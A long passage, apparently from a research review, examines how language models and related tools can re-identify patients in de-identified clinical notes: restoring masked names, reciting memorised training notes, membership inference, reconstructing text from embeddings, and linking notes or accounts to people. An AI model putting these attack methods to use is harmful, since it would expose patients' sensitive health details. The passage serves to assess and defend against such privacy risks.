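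Everyone in that test had a public web page, and the interviews contained details taken from it. The figures don't measure how many patients have notes that share details with a public profile.

### Larger models and short lists of names

Any of these tests is easier when the model is given a list of possible answers. In *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model chose among four possible values for a sensitive detail that a privacy filter had removed. It was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The surrounding text can rule out most of four diagnoses or job titles, but rarely a surname.

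Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran a similar test with names, using a much larger model than Charpentier and Lison had. They gave gpt-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion weights, a text with one marked person and ten candidate names to choose from. The clinical texts were 400 German cardiology letters from a collection that was already de-identified. The team inserted new names into the letters and then masked them again. The table gives the share of correct choices, where random guessing would get 10 percent.

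| Texts | Placeholders | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| German clinical letters | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| European court rulings | 34.0% | 11.0% |
| News and other published texts | 63.0% | 29.0% |

Maier and colleagues attribute the high scores to memorisation. News texts circulate widely and the court rulings are public, whereas access to the clinical letters is restricted. A model trained on the unmasked ruling can therefore rank the right name higher. The finding that, without documents, GLM and Mistral restored none of the direct identifiers in court rulings is consistent with this, because gpt-oss-120B is larger and only had to rank the right name above nine others, which is much easier than producing it.

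Surrogates lowered the scores, apparently because a false name in the text drew the model away from the true one. Part of this protection disappeared when the team told the model that the names were false, and its score on the court rulings rose from 11 to 16.5 percent. An attacker could also replace every surrogate with a placeholder, which reproduced the placeholder version of the rulings exactly. Patsakis and Lykousas found the same weakness in 2023. When the celebrity descriptions contained false details, GPT-3.5 at first identified nobody, but after a warning that some details were false, it named the right person in 50.4 percent of the texts.

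In a smaller test, *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) asked Claude Haiku to recover 196 personal details from 100 invented chatbot queries without giving it a list. The model recovered one of 53 names and two of 17 places when the details were replaced with placeholders, and nothing when they were replaced with surrogates. The difference between three and zero is too small to show that surrogates are safer. The model may also have copied the one name rather than restored it, because the masking tool missed about 6 percent of names in the full set of queries and the scoring counted any correct name in the model's answer.

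Jathanna argues that a larger model would do no better against surrogates, because a randomly generated value has no statistical relationship to the original. That is true of the surrogate, but the rest of the sentence can still contain clues to the original, as the two recovered places suggest. A larger model may also have memorised the source text, as gpt-oss-120B seems to have done with the news articles.

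Memory was unlikely to help the model with the German letters, and the model scored at chance on them. But the names in the letters were artificial, so they lacked the weak links that real names have with a patient's age, birthplace or language. The masking also replaced about 13 percent of the words that were not identifiers, which removed context that might have helped. A hospital could measure the effect of real names by running the same ten-name test on its own notes, with ordinary masking and well-matched decoys.

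## Experiments on models trained on notes that still contained names

Hospitals keep their original notes, and some train language models on them. A hospital may not de-identify the notes if only its own staff will use the model. It may later want to share the model, which may have memorised patients' names.

### False names in MIMIC-III

Lehman and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training BERT models on about 1.25 million MIMIC-III notes with false names in the gaps.

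Only about one in ten of these notes mentions the patient's name, and only 0.3 percent of sentences contain the surname. The team therefore also trained models on two easier versions of the text. One had the patient's name at the start of every sentence. The other consisted of artificial sentences such as "Mrs. Alice Thornbury is a patient with pneumonia", one for each of the patient's conditions.

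In the main test, the team gave a model a patient's name and ranked medical conditions by how well they completed a sentence about that patient. The AUC measures how well each ranking separated the conditions the patient had from the others.

| How the conditions were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| By how common they are, ignoring the name | 0.933 |
| BERT Base, ordinary notes | 0.529 |
| BERT Large, ordinary notes | 0.667 |
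| BERT Base, name in every sentence | 0.541 |
| BERT Base, artificial sentences | 0.784 |

An attacker would have done better to ignore the models and guess common conditions. This was true even for conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, where ranking conditions by frequency scored 0.794 and the model trained on artificial sentences scored 0.570. The team also trained a small classifier on BERT's internal representation of each name and condition. Including the name did not improve the classifier's score, which was 0.917 with the name and 0.932 without it.

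Another experiment, closer to filling a mask, gave the models a patient's first name and measured the probability they assigned to the surname. It compared the 27,906 patients whose names appeared in the notes with the other 18,614, whose names did not. For BERT Base, the AUC was 0.503, about chance, after training on ordinary notes and 0.517 when the name was in every sentence. It reached 0.733 after training on artificial sentences. Patients had an average of about 30 conditions, so in that version a typical full name appeared about 30 times in nearly identical sentences. BERT can therefore learn which surname belongs with a first name, but there was little opportunity to learn this from ordinary notes.

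Lehman and colleagues also had each model generate 500,000 short passages and searched them for patients' names. They ranked the names by how much more probable they were under the trained model than under the original BERT. For the model trained with a name in every sentence, 84 of the top 100 names belonged to patients in the notes. But the same procedure found 34 patients' names in text from the original BERT, which had never trained on MIMIC, and only 16 in text from the model trained on ordinary notes. Some of the matches were ordinary words such as "young" and "date". The team called these results inconclusive.

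The experiments provide little evidence about models that generate text from left to right. BERT generates text poorly, the attacks were simple, and Lehman and colleagues expected larger generative models to leak more. They advised researchers to share only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

### A model that recites its patients' notes

Ronaghi and colleagues found much more leakage in a generative model. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices in the United States, making three passes over the notes. Every patient had a record of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. The team chose these patients because disclosure would harm them most.

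The attacker gives the model some facts about a patient and has it write a clinical note. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker has only the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. The next two levels add the patient's name and then a partial list of medications. A better-informed attacker has the details on an appointment reminder: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the clinician's name and the practice's location. At the top two levels, the attacker also has the beginning of the latest note.

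Ronaghi and colleagues counted text as copied if at least 30 tokens in a row matched one of the patient's own notes. With the appointment details, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained such a passage. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different notes about the patient, so the details of one visit could lead the model to reproduce text from other visits. The average share of copied text rose from 4.8 percent with public facts to 85.6 percent when the attacker had the most information.

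The next table shows how well the generated notes revealed the six sensitive conditions. The last column gives the gain in average AUROC over similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Average of all six | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.020 |
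| Public facts, name and medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.223 |

With only public facts, results were close to chance, and adding the name made little difference. With the appointment details, the gain from training was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The model could not infer this information nearly as well for similar patients outside the training data, so it must have learned much of it from the notes it was trained on.

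The AUROC covers only the generated notes that mentioned the condition being tested. Across all levels of attacker knowledge, about a third of the notes mentioned abortion and about a third mentioned HIV. The attacker learns nothing about either condition from a note that mentions neither.

With the appointment details, the model was right in 98 percent of the cases in which it indicated that a patient had had an abortion. However, about half of the test patients had had one, compared with 7.7 percent of all patients in the training data. If the model's error rates stayed the same, Bayes' rule gives

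```
likelihood ratio = (0.98 / 0.02) / (0.505 / 0.495) ≈ 48
odds among all training patients = 48 × (0.077 / 0.923) ≈ 4
```

so it would be right about 80 percent of the time among the training patients. That would still be a serious disclosure, but one in five of the patients concerned would be wrongly labelled.

The team used GPT-5 to judge whether each generated note disclosed a condition. In a check of 300 notes, a human reader disagreed with 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts, mostly because the model had relied on symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts of that kind by hand and reversed 890 of them. The published figures include these corrections.

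Much of the copied text was harmless. With the appointment details, 36 percent of the copied tokens came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient does not have. Of all copied passages, 45 percent also appeared in other patients' notes. But clinicians paste old text into new notes, which makes some sensitive details easier to memorise. Of the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5 percent appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

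### Why the attack does not fill a mask

Ronaghi and colleagues gave the model a name and got a diagnosis. Restoring a redacted name means inferring it from a note that already contains the diagnosis, so their result does not show whether the model can do this.

The two tasks are related, though, and an attacker with a list of possible patients could try to reverse the first one. By Bayes' rule,

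```
P(name | note) is proportional to P(note | name) × P(name)
```

The attacker would put each patient's details at the top of the masked note and see which version made the rest of the text most probable. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this. Their results suggest that a list of names alone would not be enough, because a name added little without the other appointment details. A list with birth dates, clinicians and visit dates might work much better. A hospital could run this test before sharing its own model.

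The attack by Furukawa and Oprea is closer to filling a mask. Their best-informed attacker has a medical or legal conversation with the personal details removed, and queries a model fine-tuned on the original. The missing details are invented email addresses, cities and dates of birth. Other attackers have only a summary of at most two sentences, or fewer than ten keywords. Furukawa and Oprea found that even limited context can substantially improve recovery. But the attacker always knows the person's name, so the experiments do not test whether the model could restore it.

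Both studies also cover only particular kinds of model. Ronaghi and colleagues did not further train their model to act as a chatbot. They note that such training could make it less likely to reproduce notes but more likely to answer requests for private information.

### Hospital models trained for a single task

A hospital may train a model for one task, such as suggesting diagnoses, rather than to write whole notes. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues at Yale fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to list diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results, using 10,000 identifiable records from emergency patients. They then gave the model the beginning of each record and had it write the rest.

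The outputs contained 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the corresponding patients' records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The team used software to find them and checked each one by hand. The names include clinicians as well as patients. The team did not report how many identifiers the original Llama 3 would have produced from the same prompts, so some of the 3,192 could be lucky guesses or details copied from the prompt.

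For longer passages, the team compared the fine-tuned model with the original. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 2.3 percent of cases, and the original model in none. Given the first 500 tokens, the fine-tuned model did so in 28.2 percent of cases and the original in 7.2 percent. Fine-tuning therefore made the model memorise some text. The original model's matches presumably came from standard phrases or text repeated from the prompt.

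Li and colleagues read 200 outputs more closely and found 30 identifiers that their software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or which relative had described the patient's symptoms. Removing names before training would not have prevented the model from memorising these details.

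Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They trained seven models to write follow-up plans, then gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it wrote the name exactly. They ran the same test on the models before this training, a control missing from the Yale count. They also counted outputs that contained any name from the collection, whether or not it was the right one.

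| Model | Right name, before training | Right name, after | Any name, before | Any name, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 945 | 4,803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 1,781 | 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 | 1,406 | 1,539 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 1,234 | 499 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 1,183 | 1,437 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 3,272 | 9,185 |

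Training on the notes did not consistently help the models give the right name. The summaries were private, so the original models probably got names right by luck or from clues in the preceding text. If the team had tested only the trained Gemma 3 12B, its 40 correct names would have looked like evidence of memorisation.

Five of the seven models wrote names from the collection more often after training, though usually in the wrong place. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of such outputs rose from 1,781 to 5,469, but the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310. Many of the names may be common enough to appear by chance.

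What the models were trained to write may explain much of the difference from Qwen3.5-9B. The Munich models received text containing names, but the follow-up plans they learned to write did not include them. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model to continue the text of the notes. The studies also differ in language, model size and how often text was repeated, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor matters.

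Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on MIMIC-III. It reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 15.3 percent of the tests, compared with 0.1 percent for Llama 2. This is strong evidence that a model can memorise MIMIC notes, but Me-LLaMA memorised the masked text, without the patients' names.

### An attack on software that removes names

De-identification software can be a privacy risk if its developers train it on notes that contain names. AnonCAT, for example, is a model that finds identifiers in British hospital records. Its developers fine-tuned it on 560 documents from University College London Hospitals in which people had marked the identifiers by hand.

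In *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs*, Sutton, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to use AnonCAT to restore patients' names. They passed masked notes through it and recorded its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a second model to write the missing name from the masked text and those numbers. The second model's first guess was right for about 2 percent of names, and with up to ten guesses it was right for at most about 8 percent.

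The names probably did not come from AnonCAT's training data, because AnonCAT was trained on British notes and Sutton and colleagues tested the attack on American ones. The American collection contains 1,304 records from 296 patients, and the team split it by file instead of by patient, so notes about the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The second model could therefore have learned a name from one note and used it in another.

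The test set had 236 examples, so 2 percent is about five correct names. Sutton and colleagues assumed that random guessing would get none right, but that baseline is insufficient for a model trained on notes about some of the same patients. They could have trained the second model without AnonCAT's hidden states for comparison, or put all of each patient's notes in either the training set or the test set. The experiment therefore does not show that AnonCAT leaks the names in its training data.

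### What differential privacy changes

Sutton and colleagues also attacked versions of AnonCAT trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible models. The procedure satisfies the definition if

```
P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ
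```

for every such pair of training sets and every S. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is near zero, the model is almost as likely to turn out the same whether or not Mrs. Thornbury's note was in the training data, so an attacker can learn little about her note from it.

Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model's weights and adds random noise to every update. More noise gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. If δ is zero, the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most 1.11 with a privacy budget of 0.1, 7.4 with a budget of 2, and nearly 3,000 with a budget of 8.

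A differential privacy guarantee usually covers one record, but a patient may have many. For k records, a budget of ε per record grows to about kε. Patients in the family-practice collection had 14 notes on average, so a budget of 0.1 per note would become 1.4 for a typical patient. A hospital that wants to protect patients must therefore limit the combined influence of each patient's notes.

Differential privacy made AnonCAT much worse at finding identifiers.

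| Privacy budget | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| 8 | 0.781 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| 0.1 | 0.699 | 0.653 |

The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged strings that are identifiers. At the strictest setting, the program missed about 30 percent of identifiers. A hospital that used it would protect the people in the 560 training documents but leave many more names in the notes it later processed. Sutton and colleagues report that the UK's data protection regulator has suggested 95 percent accuracy as acceptable for such software, and all three private versions fell well short of that.

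The attack also became less successful, but this is weak evidence that differential privacy protected the training data. The names in the test were not from AnonCAT's training documents, so there was no memorization of them to reduce. The added noise may instead have made the hidden states less useful to the second model.

The Munich experiments are more informative because the training data contained the names being tested. Differential privacy reduced the number of outputs containing any name from the discharge summaries by more than 60 percent, the largest reduction of any method Szep and colleagues tried. However, training with it was unstable, and some models produced repetitive text when attacked. Methods applied after ordinary training, such as teaching the model to prefer masked text, gave more consistent results but lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

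### Names recovered from embeddings

Hospitals can also expose names without training a model on their notes. Many search systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and store the embeddings in a database. To answer a question, the system looks for passages whose embeddings are similar to the question's. An outside company may run the database and receive the embeddings but not the text.

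Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker can often reconstruct a text from its embedding. Their program, Vec2Text, guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the guess. It repeats this for many rounds. The attacker needs access to the embedding model but not to its weights.

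"Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text" tested Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs text from its embedding, on MIMIC-III notes with the false names that Lehman and colleagues had inserted. Each note was cut to 32 tokens and kept only if it still contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 94 percent of first names, 95 percent of last names and 89 percent of full names. Its first guesses contained only 11 percent of the full names, so it recovered most of them by correcting those guesses. It reconstructed 26 percent of the notes exactly. In one of the failures, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson".

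The embedding model processed text that still contained these names, and their spelling affected the embeddings, so recovering them did not involve restoring masked names. If a hospital masks a patient's name before computing a note's embedding, the name does not affect the embedding, so a perfect reconstruction would contain the placeholder. Embeddings of the original note need the same protection as the note itself.

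Longer passages are harder to reconstruct. In tests on web text with an OpenAI embedding model, Vec2Text recovered 61 percent of passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8 percent of those averaging 81 tokens. Adding random noise to the embeddings can also make reconstruction harder. In another test, Morris and colleagues found a noise level that cut the reconstruction score to 13 percent of its original value and reduced search quality by only about 2 percent. They describe this as a defence against simple attacks, and a program trained on noisy embeddings might recover more text.

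### Recognising a note from the training data

A model trained only on masked notes can still reveal which notes were in its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a note tests whether it was among them. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so the attacker looks for unusually high confidence.

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, tested this on a program that assigns the 50 most common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They trained it on 8,066 masked summaries and used its scores for each code to distinguish those summaries from others. The attack had an AUC of 0.79, a much stronger signal than the faint one in the Osler models. It flagged training summaries at a rate 47 percentage points higher than other summaries.

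This was close to a worst case, because Sarkar and colleagues trained the attack on examples they knew to be in the training data. A real attacker would normally have to train a similar program and hope that it behaved the same way. With half as many summaries, each cut from 4,000 tokens to 1,500, the attack weakened and its AUC fell to 0.74.

Masking names does little to prevent membership attacks, because the rest of the note is enough to recognise it. Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier work by Vakili and Dalianis in which a membership attack worked about equally well whether the training notes contained real names or substitutes. The attack does not restore names, and someone who already has a patient's note gains little from learning that it was in MIMIC-III. Membership matters more if it reveals something the note does not mention, such as that the patient took part in a study of a stigmatised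 illness.

### Whether synthetic notes help

Hospitals could train models on synthetic notes instead of real ones, but how well this protects patients depends on how they produce the notes. Sarkar and colleagues extracted up to 1,000 key phrases from each masked summary and asked GPT-3.5 to write a patient description containing those phrases in the same order. They then trained the coding program on these descriptions and tested whether an attacker could recognise the real summaries used to produce them.

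The attack had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.75 against a program trained on the same number of real summaries. Accuracy, measured by F1 score, also fell only slightly, from 0.69 to between 0.66 and 0.68. The similarity is unsurprising, because a text that repeats hundreds of phrases from a note in order is close to a paraphrase of it. Notes based on less detail might protect patients better, but the AUC was still 0.71 or 0.72 with 250 key phrases.

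A model trained on notes that contain real names can reproduce those names in the synthetic notes it writes. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) tested this by planting five invented identifiers, such as names and addresses, in the training data 100 times each. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. Most patients' details would be repeated far less often, so this rate can't be assumed to apply to real identifiers.

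*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes a common check on synthetic data. The developer compares the synthetic records with the real records used in training and with other real records left out of training. If the synthetic records are more similar to the training records, the model may have copied from them. One surname in an otherwise new note would barely affect this measure, so a hospital would also have to search the synthetic notes for its patients' names.

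## Attempts to link whole notes to people without filling in the masks

In a linkage attack, an attacker can identify a patient without filling in any mask. For example, they could match the details in Mrs. Thornbury's note to a list of Boston-area church organists and take her name from the list.

The easiest link to make is from a masked note to its original. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, consider an attacker who searches the original collection for phrases from the masked text. The words "outside the church where she plays the organ" probably occur in only one of the hospital's notes, so an employee who can search the records could use them to find the unmasked version. As a defence, Lison and Anderson identify word sequences that appear, alone or in combination, in fewer than k documents, and have a language model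 reword them until the search no longer works. This was effective on court cases and Wikipedia biographies, and the new text stayed faithful to the content. Because the content is preserved, the defence would not stop someone who already knows that the patient plays the organ.

### From hospital tables to notes

The best-known linkage attack used tabular data. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees, with names removed, and compared them with the voter register of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six voters shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's ZIP code. Jiang and colleagues credit this work with shaping the Safe Harbor list.

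Sweeney later estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and ZIP code single out 87 percent of Americans. Another analysis of the same census put the figure at 61 percent, according to Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*.

Newspapers can take the place of the voter register, because a news story often gives a person's name, age and home town along with what happened, which is most of what an attacker needs. In 2013 Sweeney bought a file of hospital stays from Washington State, again without names, and searched it for people whose accidents or illnesses had been in the news. Of 81 cases, 35 matched exactly one record.

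Attacks on properly de-identified data have been less successful. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Just one of the six targeted data that met a recognised standard such as HIPAA's, and it identified 0.013 percent of the records, or about one in 7,700. The review dates from 2011, when matching prose to people at scale still took a lot of manual work.

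### Matching heart patients' notes to a table

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match masked notes to patients in a table. The notes came from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and were about people with heart failure.

The attacker's table had 14 fields: the note's date and type, and the patient's record number, sex, date of birth, race, ethnicity, date of death (in two formats), two address lines, city, state and ZIP code. It did not include names, so a name that the masking missed could not lead directly to a match.

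One neural network converts the note into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each row of the table. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, which the model turns into a probability:

```
P(patient | note) = exp(score of this patient)
                    / sum of exp(score) over all patients
```

The team trained the model on notes masked with the tool under test and then tried it on other patients' notes. With almost nothing masked, it picked the right patient about 90 percent of the time. The best masking tool, a neural network called ClinicalBERT, reduced this to about 40 percent by masking 5 percent of the text. With more than 20 percent masked, the model still picked the right patient out of several thousand for 9 percent of the notes. A random guess would be right less than 0.1 percent of the time.

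The other two tools were Philter, which relies mainly on rules, and BiLSTM-CRF, a neural network developed for Dutch records. Both left more notes identifiable than ClinicalBERT did, but the comparison was uneven because only ClinicalBERT and BiLSTM-CRF give each word a confidence score. The team used those scores to mask the most likely identifiers first. With Philter, it masked the flagged words in random order.

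Morris and colleagues examined the heavily masked notes that the model still matched and attributed about half of the matches to quasi-identifiers. In one case, the patient's age, sex and city of origin were enough, because nobody else in the table shared all three. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the city, so that note still contained an identifier that the masking had missed, and some of the others may too. The 9 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients would remain identifiable after perfect masking.

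The notes were also unusually revealing. When the team used the first note on file for each patient, the model was only 5 percent accurate. They then chose notes that contained as many of the table's fields as possible and let the model read more of each one, which raised accuracy on the training notes to 90 percent. But the model was small and made mistakes that a careful human reader would not. In lightly masked notes, it sometimes chose the wrong patient with a stated probability of 0.95 or more, even though a record number was visible. A current model would probably match more of these notes, but ordinary notes would contain less information for it to match.

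The results are most relevant to people who already have such a table, for example hospital staff, contractors or thieves who have stolen part of the patient database. An outsider with a voter register would lack the record numbers and the dates of the notes.

### Why masking leaves a route to the patient

Jiang and colleagues explain the remaining risk with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. Simplified, theirs looks like this:

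```
identity → birth date, ZIP code → note
identity → diagnosis            → note
identity → hobbies and the like → note
```

De-identification removes the last arrow in the top line. The other two lines remain, so a reader can still reason backwards from a diagnosis or a hobby to the kind of person who has it, and then to a likely ZIP code. Jiang and colleagues call these routes backdoor paths. They argue that no masking tool can close them without removing the medical content that makes the notes useful.

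To measure how much information remains after de-identification, they trained models to predict which of New York's five boroughs a patient lived in, or whether the patient lived elsewhere. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than chance.

| Text given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| Masked note | 78.35% |
| Original note | 82.78% |

The masked note was nearly as informative as the original. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk lies in the text that hospitals consider safe to share. The gap may instead be small because the originals seldom state where the patient lives. A model that could read a ZIP code in every note should score close to 100 percent, so the identifiers were apparently absent from many notes or from the parts the model used.

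The model could also have guessed the borough from the masked notes by recognising where they were written, rather than from patients' hobbies and circumstances. The hospital system has three locations, and each may have its own templates, abbreviations and clinics. Philter, which did the masking here too, may also have missed some place names. These objections apply less to the 58.57 percent from diagnosis alone, but that is a weak signal.

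### Six predictions and a random draw

The full attack used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone. Jiang and colleagues masked the notes and set aside a tenth of the patients, about 17,000, for the test. They then trained a separate BERT model to predict each of six attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Sex | 2 |
| Borough, or outside the city | 6 |
| Year of the note, 2012 to 2021 | 10 |
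| Month of the note | 12 |
| Income of the area, above or below the median | 2 |
| Insurance, public or private | 2 |

The models predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time. They did worst on the month, but still better than chance. Training on 1,000 examples was enough to beat chance on all six attributes.

The attacker then filters a database of patients by the predicted values and draws one person at random from those who remain. The filter can be loose. For example, the attacker can keep the three likeliest boroughs instead of one, or ignore the month by keeping all twelve. The chance of success is

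```
risk = P(the right patient is in the group) × 1 / (size of the group)
```

In a hypothetical example, a strict filter keeps the right patient 10 percent of the time and leaves 30 people, so the risk is 0.10 × 1/30, or about 0.33 percent. A looser filter that keeps the right patient half the time but leaves 500 people gives a risk of 0.5 × 1/500, or 0.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of settings, and the highest risk they found was 0.34 percent. When they instead filtered by the most common value of each attribute, whatever the note contained, the highest risk was 0.0091 percent, so using the models raised it about 37-fold.

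The six attributes are too coarse to single out many people, even when every prediction is right. They allow 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 combinations. If an attacker knew all six values for each of 17,000 patients, with one note per patient, the average success rate would be the number of combinations that occur among the patients divided by the number of patients, which is at most 5,760/17,000, or 34 percent. The actual attack's success rate was a hundredth of that, mainly because it had to get several uncertain predictions right at once.

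### What the 0.34 percent means for other collections

Jiang and colleagues calculate that a risk of 0.34 percent would mean re-identifying roughly 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV. The multiplication is correct (0.0034 × 50,920 ≈ 173), but it assumes that the risk stays the same as the number of candidates grows, whereas the formula implies that the risk changes.

The 0.0091 percent baseline helps show how many candidates there were. An attacker who always filters by the same values gets the same group every time. If that group contains g of N patients, it includes the right patient with probability g/N, and a random draw from it then succeeds with probability 1/g. The overall chance of success is therefore 1/N, however strict the filter is. A baseline of 0.0091 percent would imply about 11,000 candidates, which is much closer to the 17,000 test patients than to the full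 170,283. The match is only rough, perhaps because the team estimated the chance of finding the right group by multiplying the success rates for the separate attributes.

If the candidates were the 17,000 test patients, a list of 50,920 similar patients would make each group about three times as large. The risk would fall to about 0.11 percent:

```
0.0034 × 17,000/50,920 ≈ 0.0011
0.0011 × 50,920 ≈ 58 patients
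```

The expected number of correct matches would be about 58, the same as in the original test, because the larger number of notes and the larger groups cancel out. The attacker would also have more than 50,000 wrong names and no direct way to tell them from the correct ones.

The same problem affects a larger extrapolation by Jiang and colleagues, who apply the 0.34 percent to the 278 million Americans living in urban areas and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. Exposing that many people would require attackers to have a separate list for every group of about 17,000 patients.

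The team assumes that the attacker's database contains every patient, and acknowledges that a partial list would make the attack harder. By their formula, though, a partial list need not lower the average success rate. If it contains a random half of the patients, the right one is missing half the time, but the groups are also half as large, so a draw is twice as likely to succeed when the patient is listed. Including people who were never patients would hinder the attack more. Among the roughly 8 million residents of New York City, an attacker using the same predictions would find the right person less than once in 100,000 attempts.

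An outside attacker would also struggle to apply the filters. The year and month are those of the note, so the attacker's database has to show when each person was treated, as well as their type of insurance. Files stolen from an insurer might include this information, but voter registers, which Jiang and colleagues mention as a possible source, don't include either detail.

The true risk could be higher, because the BERT models had only 110 million weights and a real attacker who could look people up would not draw at random from a group. Jiang and colleagues expect an agent that can search the web and social media to do much better at picking the right person. Risk also varies around the average. Someone with an uncommon combination of attributes may be in a group of two or three, and a rare illness, which the attack did not use as a filter, could narrow the group further.

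### Why results from online accounts transfer only in part

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the stronger attack, but on internet users instead of patients. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts.

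A language model first summarised what each account revealed about its owner. An embedding search then found the 100 accounts most similar to a given profile. One model chose the best match or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence level. Changing the confidence required for an answer trades recall (here, the share of people correctly found) against precision (the share of answers that are right). The table shows recall at 90 percent precision.

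| Candidate accounts | Embedding search only | With a model choosing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. The paper's headline figure is up to 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision.

Recall fell only slowly as candidates were added, whereas doubling the number of candidates halves the chance that the random draw in the NYU attack picks the right person. Enough distinctive details can identify someone even among many candidates. Whether linkage threatens patients on a similar scale therefore depends largely on how many such details a masked note contains and whether they also appear in public sources.

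Hacker News posts contain many identifying details, and LinkedIn profiles list the same jobs and schools that people mention in their posts. The account owners had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so many were probably not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that this may overstate how many people the attack would find in practice. The team also left in employers, towns and the names of colleagues. Safe Harbor would remove towns and employers' names from a patient's note, and LinkedIn profiles rarely mention medical events such as a heart bypass.

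Another test matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums. At 90 percent precision, the attack found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten. A long social history could likewise be easier to link to a patient than a nursing note with one remark about the patient's former job.

Many patients have no detailed public profile at all, so an attacker also has to know when to give up. Let m be the share of people who have a match among the candidates, R the recall, W the share of those people for whom the attack gives a wrong answer, and F the share of unmatchable people for whom it gives any answer. Then

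```
precision = m·R / (m·R + m·W + (1 − m)·F)
```

Lermen and colleagues used Reddit accounts split by date to calculate that the attack would keep a recall of about 9 percent at 90 percent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That requires F, the rate of false matches among people who have no true match, to be at most about one in a million. They tested 5,000 unmatchable accounts, which is far too few to measure such a low rate. Even with no errors on those accounts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would reduce precision to about 1.5 percent. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about groups in which few people have a public counterpart.

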